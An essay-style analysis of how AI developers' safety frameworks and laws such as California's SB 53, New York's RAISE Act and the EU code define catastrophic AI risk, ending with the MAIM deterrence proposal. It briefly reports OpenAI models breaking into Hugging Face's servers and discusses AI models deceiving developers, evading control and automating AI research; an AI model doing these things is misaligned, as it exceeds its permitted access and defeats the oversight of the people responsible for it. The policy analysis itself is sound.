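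| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Severe harm": death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not in the definition | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Catastrophic risk": the most severe potential harms, with no figure | Included by name, as "existential threats" | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |

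OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk partly as severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals", which could have meant fifty people or a million. The 2025 version improved on this by specifying the death or grave injury of thousands of people. That is close to Al Mauroni's test for a WMD, a thousand casualties, which the gas attack on Halabja would meet but the attack on the Tokyo subway would not. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is thousands of times larger than either threshold.

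OpenAI's definition is stricter about deaths than about financial losses. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so a few thousand deaths would come to tens of billions of dollars, whereas OpenAI's financial limit is in the hundreds of billions. That seems reasonable, since people can recover from financial losses.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has the same weakness as Gladstone's footnote. It gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk but sets no lower limit. The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

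Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers only those that could cause events at least as bad as Covid-19. In practice, that limits the threshold to biology, because chemicals don't spread from person to person.

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's hacking ability. So Anthropic doesn't base all of its decisions about dangerous models on the thresholds.

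Google DeepMind and Meta have similar frameworks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, February 2025) compared company frameworks and found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed on which risks to cover. All three included CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously, and some also considered persuasion and deception. Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

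### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would have rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company removed persuasion in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

Under the new rules, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021), and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion excludes slow damage that people could still repair, so it would exclude most of Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe until the damage became irreversible.

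OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. This framework includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The 2025 revision also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI gave two sensible reasons: a bomb-maker needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply, and the company can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But it wrote that nuclear risks were likely to be of "substantially greater severity". Nuclear weapons, which gave the term WMD its meaning, are therefore missing from the risks OpenAI tracks most closely, partly because they are hard to study.

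OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds. Under the 2023 version, a model that enabled anyone to make a known CBRN weapon would have counted as Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the risk. The 2025 version has no such clause, so the same model would apparently count only as High. But the Critical threshold for hacking became easier to reach. It used to require a model that could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", and now it requires one that can do so in many well-protected critical systems.

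Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

A new clause that seems more important lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Several companies could each conclude that they were adding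 little to the risk, even if together they were adding a lot.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further with the same reasoning in February 2026. Under its original policy, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

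Anthropic had been loosening the details of its policy for some time, as its online version history shows (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's first year, the company finished a round of tests three days late. The October 2024 version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Each change had a decent reason, but together they left more to the company's judgement.

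It was becoming difficult to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

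Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures alone. In return, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

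Anthropic has kept part of its old promise. It will delay its work if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold and can't yet make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. But it makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which seems the most likely situation and a particularly dangerous one. The company concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

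Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, or even do harm. But any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

Its critics have since become louder. In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organisers cited the February decision as one reason. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months.

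On 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors.

Amodei (2026) wrote about the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The delay is evidence against the idea that a leading company can't realistically slow down alone. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose the timing and terms itself. A promise made in advance would matter most when pausing was expensive and the company didn't want to do it.

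### Abilities and deaths

Testers can count how many tasks an AI model completes, but they can't measure how many deaths it could cause. Someone has to judge whether the score amounts to a dangerous ability, and whether that ability could realistically lead to thousands of deaths. Companies mostly make the second judgement when they write the framework, before the model exists.

The hardest test of OpenAI's rules so far was Astra, which preceded the GPT-6.1 Astra that the company later withheld. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, concluded that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough to designate the model Critical, the first time it had done so for any model. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, says that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown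 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's framework links this ability to catastrophe through attacks on military or industrial systems. The evidence for that link is much weaker than the evidence about the ability itself, because past cyberattacks have killed few people. OpenAI was still right to act on the test results, because the alternative was to wait and see whether attacks killed people.

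OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the company for leaving those safeguards unspecified. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023.

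OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the meantime, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in response to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, but let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework required. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work, but it was improvising its standard for what was safe enough when the model already existed.

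Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even less directly tied to a death toll. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research was plausibly a major cause. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

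Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize". In a financial filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

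The independent evaluator METR distinguished most clearly between crossing a threshold and posing a catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. A model should cross an early-warning threshold before it becomes dangerous, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model is just from hearing that it crossed one.

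Companies can also set the same kind of threshold at very different points. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either an AI researcher of superhuman ability or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is easier to reach, but reaching it triggers tighter security, more monitoring and outside review rather than the halt that OpenAI's rule calls for.

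### Limits on risk instead of ability

Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for its risk. They want developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, compare the model with a suitable baseline, and leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. They also want governments, independent experts and others to help set the limits, which companies now mostly set for themselves.

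Their list of possible intolerable harms is much longer than the companies' lists, and includes toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and loss of control. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use. After workshops and further policy debate, they concluded that the most likely harm would come from the combined effects of AI in important services, such as large-scale discrimination.

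That is a fair criticism of frameworks that consider only sudden disasters. But the paper's definition also includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", which is so broad that it could cover the effects of television. People disagree about which changes are unwelcome, and it is hard to see how a developer could test for one before releasing a model. Raman and colleagues provide a template for setting limits and recommend some thresholds, but they say they do not explicitly draw red lines.

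A limit on risk is easier to apply when harm is counted in deaths. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add no more than ten expected deaths a year. The model could add at most a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or a 1 in a million yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. Such a limit makes the trade-off between likelihood and severity explicit, which a capability threshold doesn't do.

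The regulator would still need the probabilities. In the invented pandemic example from the discussion of biological weapons, AI added 400 expected deaths a year on one assumption and four on the sceptic's. With a limit of ten, whether the model is over it depends on which assumption is right, and a regulator could not determine that from any of the trials. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend erring on the side of safety, so a regulator who followed their advice would probably have to treat the model as over the limit.

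## Catastrophic risk as written into law

Companies choose and revise their own limits, but several legislatures have now set limits for them. The first was California's, whose *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was approved by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. New York has since adopted nearly the same definition, and Anthropic used the same figures in a draft bill it took to Congress.

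### Fifty people, a billion dollars, one incident

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property also qualifies. Either way, the harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

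1. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is close to Gladstone's category, with numbers added. The first route is WMD-enabling risk, and the third is loss of control. The second is closest to WMD-like risk but covers only part of it, because the AI has to act more or less alone. If a gang used AI agents to open a dam, supervised them closely and drowned a thousand people, the case would seem to fall outside all three routes, unless a court read "evading control" very broadly. Kallenborn similarly left drone swarms under human control out of the WMD category. Legislators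 may have thought that ordinary criminal law could deal with the gang, although they included poisoners, whom it could also deal with.

The threshold is lower than it looks because serious injuries count toward it. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway would probably qualify, since it severely injured about 50 people in addition to those it killed.

The financial test is narrower than it looks. Property can be intangible, so it presumably includes data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count, and lost sales may not either. Much of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack, for example, was lost business rather than damage to property.

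The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This is a sensible way to write uplift into law and, like OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, it stops developers from comparing a new model only with the previous one. The second covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The third covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a swarm that the Pentagon lawfully used in combat would not count, regardless of the number of deaths.

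The definition's scope depends most on the word "material", but the statute sets no minimum probability for a risk to be material. A 1% chance of 60 deaths might qualify while a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction might not, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.6 in the first case and about 8,000 in the second.

### What a developer then has to do

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which Gladstone's example rules would have forbidden training, but California attaches disclosure duties to it instead of a ban. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

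- publish a safety framework and follow it, and if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days;
- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and say how far outsiders were involved, when they release a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

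All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish staff who warn the authorities about it.

Developers must report some of these incidents even when they are not catastrophic. A developer must file a report if it loses control of a model and even one person is hurt. If nobody is hurt, the duty to report depends mostly on whether the model deceived its developer to get around controls. To count, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models met these conditions when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

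The state defines the harm, but each company still decides which abilities could lead to it. The company's framework has to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but no official has to approve them. A company could set poor thresholds and still comply with the law by describing them accurately. However, if a large developer breaks the rules in its own framework, the attorney general can now take it to court. The company can avoid this by changing the rules first, as long as it publicly explains why.

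The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large". The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers. The law doesn't require a licence or approval before release, create a power to stop a dangerous model, or add new liability for the harm a model does. A developer that concluded its model posed a serious catastrophic risk could still release it if its framework allowed this and it published the required summary.

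In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, which the government should set rather than the companies. That seems right for dangerous releases, but disclosure can still help before a release by giving outsiders something to check.

### From Biden's order to SB 53

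The three routes in SB 53 resemble a list in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Its three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to design or get CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California later used.

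The definition in Biden's executive order was based on what a model could do and set no minimum number of deaths. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

The idea of measuring the harm came from a 2024 California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, sponsored it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models more advanced than any then known.

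SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and listed four kinds:

- a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person;
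- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The last of these serves the same purpose as the future-weapons clause of 1948 and has the same weakness, because people can disagree about what is "comparable". The bill also did not specify how many casualties count as "mass".

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released one that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation led to death or serious damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million.

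Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, and he worried about holding back innovation.

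The point about smaller models was reasonable, but it can't have been decisive, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and ignores where people use them. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The biggest change was in the burden on developers. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 is largely an attempt to carry out that advice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noticed the same move from liability to transparency in other states' bills and attributed it partly to the fight over SB 1047.

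The state senate passed an early version of the lighter bill by 37 votes to 0, and the assembly approved the final one by 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener had replaced "mass casualties" with a figure of 50 and doubled the financial floor to $1 billion. The findings don't explain why the figure is 50. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk."

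### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act originally set a higher casualty threshold than California's law, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the same $1 billion threshold for damage. It also had a stricter test of causation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

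Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They were meant to make the law easier for developers to follow, but they also halved the number of casualties needed to meet the definition.

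The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's three routes and three exclusions almost word for word. The differences are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. Large developers also have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

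Illinois has become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Four risks without a number in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" where American laws use "catastrophic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

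In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) has a chapter on safety that lists four systemic risks which signatories must always consider:

1. help with CBRN attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control, defined as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
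3. large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Three of these overlap with California's routes. The cyber risk is wider because it covers attacks whether or not a person supervises them. Loss of control counts even before anyone has been hurt. Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53, and has had none in OpenAI's main framework since 2025. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, economic security and "non-human welfare". Among other factors, they consider whether a harm would be hard to reverse, but a reversible harm can still qualify.

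Without a number, it is harder to say what the code doesn't cover. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting tried to limit the code in another way, by saying they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might soon be trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

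The code is more specific about incidents. Signatories have two days to report that their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for even a single death. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the potential penalties are much larger than in California.

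### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the states' definitions, its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

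On 23 July the two turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte, and it now has two rivals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared all three on 4 December:

| Proposal | Status | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
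|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Trahan; Obernolte is not formally on it | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

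None of the three drafts is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three, but most of it would not apply for 18 months.

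Under SB 53, a low harm threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk means some extra paperwork for developers. If the government can keep a model off the market, the same definition determines when it may do so, and developers therefore have a strong reason to dispute the wording.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of Anthropic's draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill takes its figures from California's law but uses them to limit the regulator's power. The word "imminent" may matter more than either figure, because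 a model that could help thousands of people make a virus might not pose an imminent risk until one of them was about to try.

### Three invented events

The definitions look alike until one applies them to cases. Here are three invented ones, all of which the developer could have foreseen:

- Someone makes a chemical weapon with expert instructions from a model, which were not available elsewhere, and releases it in a crowd. It kills 60 people and seriously injures 20.
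- AI agents destroy $2 billion worth of computers and data. Nobody is hurt.
- A developer permanently loses control of a powerful system, which so far has hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

| Definition | Chemical release | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Yes | Only if nobody meaningfully supervised the agents, or they evaded control | Only if a single incident above the floor is a foreseeable and material risk |
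| RAISE as first passed | No, since 80 casualties are fewer than 100 | Only if the agents acted without meaningful human involvement | Not by itself |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, but "mass casualties" has no figure | Yes, if they hit critical infrastructure or had little supervision | Not by itself |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | No, because the weapon is not biological | Yes, if the risk was imminent | Only if harm above the floor is imminent |
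| EU code | Yes | Yes, if the attack was sophisticated | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 | No | No | Probably |

No two rows are the same. The 2022 act, in which Congress required an assessment of risks to civilisation, has nearly the opposite coverage to the state laws. It would exclude the two events that qualify most easily under California law and include the one that qualifies there only indirectly.

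That indirect route would often be enough, because SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event and does not require that anyone has died. A capable system that no one could stop would very likely create a material risk of more than 50 deaths. The definition is harder to apply to a system that takes over peacefully, keeps everyone fed and never gives power back. Toby Ord would call that an existential catastrophe, but it might not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless the takeover counted as theft.

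### From fifty deaths to everyone

SB 53's single category spans about eight powers of ten, from a floor of 50 deaths to the extinction of all 8.3 billion or so people alive. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is more than five powers of ten above California's floor and about three below extinction.

The statute does not mention extinction, and it imposes the same duties for the smallest and largest catastrophes it covers. The legislature wrote in its findings that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but no duty in the law depends on that scale. Companies may use several tiers of thresholds in their frameworks, but the law leaves it to them to distinguish a serious chemical attack from human extinction.

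The main argument for a low numerical threshold is that people can apply it. A judge can determine whether an event had more than 50 victims, but would struggle to decide whether it had set back human civilisation. A low threshold also covers the smaller events that are likely to happen first. Regulators can learn from an attack that kills 60 people and tighten the rules afterwards, but a pandemic may leave them no chance to do so. Much of the same knowledge and equipment is useful for both small and large attacks, so a developer that guards against small ones is probably also reducing the risk of large ones.

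SB 53 mostly concerns risks that haven't materialised, and its threshold of more than 50 casualties is less useful before an event, when there are no casualties to count, than after one. Any real help with a nerve agent could plausibly lead to more than 50 casualties, so the threshold probably excludes very little under the first route. The attorney general can enforce the requirements that a company publish its documents, tell the truth, report incidents and follow its own framework. Compliance with these is fairly easy to check, but most of them would be just as easy to check if the threshold were 500.

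Critics can fairly say that 50 casualties or $1 billion is an ordinary disaster. A bad train crash can seriously injure more than 50 people, and the United States had 27 weather disasters in 2024 that cost at least $1 billion each. Calling events of that size "catastrophic" may weaken the word, as charging a man over a pressure-cooker bomb under the WMD statute weakened the term "WMD". This matters little while the consequence is a published report, but it would matter more if officials could halt a model on the same grounds.

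The single-incident rule is a more serious problem because it excludes slow and scattered harm, however large the total. For example, the deaths that researchers have blamed on ransomware were spread over several years and many hospitals. If AI agents acting without human supervision made such attacks far more common, thousands of people might die without any single attack killing more than 50. The rule would also exclude Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

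Without the rule, though, every successful model might count as a catastrophic risk, and the category would no longer distinguish unusual risks. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, and almost any product that popular will have some part in more than 50 deaths over a few years. Instead of the rule, legislators could add up only harms with a common cause, such as one flaw in a model or one group of attackers. SB 1047 went some way towards this, since its clause on critical infrastructure covered a series of cyberattacks as well as a single one.

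## Whether advanced AI should be treated like nuclear weapons

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it mostly require AI companies to publish documents. Governments control nuclear weapons much more strictly, by guarding the materials, inspecting one another's plants, and sometimes bombing states they suspect of developing such weapons. Someone who accepts that AI is "WMD-like" may well conclude that it needs the same treatment. Gladstone's proposed licences and treaty went some way in that direction, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) took the nuclear comparison much further.

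Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They want states to deter rivals from racing to superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthen their own AI industries. The first two aims draw heavily on the Cold War.

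### Deterrence by sabotage

The deterrence idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state doesn't launch its nuclear weapons because the victim would retaliate with its own. Under MAIM, a state doesn't race to build superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals no longer protected them. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise of good behaviour, but they could stop the project. Frontier training needs data centres that are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*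 summarises the means of attack, which range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss this ladder of escalation in advance and to allow inspections. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without humans. It may be hard to tell when a rival has crossed it. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but its staff still work there, and there may be no clear point at which their work stops mattering. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since there are other reasons not to attack the grid.

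Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and being sabotaged costs the state an extra C on top of the lost project. Racing is then worthwhile whenever

(1 − p) × V > p × C

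If C is zero, the state should race unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If C equals V, a chance of successful sabotage above one half is enough to deter it, and if C is nine times V, a chance above one in ten is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face growing pressure from its rivals, which in effect raises C. But a harsher penalty also gives the state that suffers it more reason to retaliate.

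*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI down, not stop it permanently. It also says that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, and think agreed rules are safer than panic. They seem right if governments already believe that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Otherwise, threats against data centres could create a new conflict.

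MAIM also resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which had included bombing Iranian nuclear sites three months before they wrote. A series of attacks on one country's enrichment plants is therefore a closer nuclear precedent for MAIM, and it is less reassuring than decades without a nuclear war.

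### Where the comparison holds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting models' weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. They would treat the chips somewhat like enriched uranium. They also point to chemical and biological weapons, where governments already restrict access to precursors and dangerous pathogens. How well this works depends on which feature of AI one compares:

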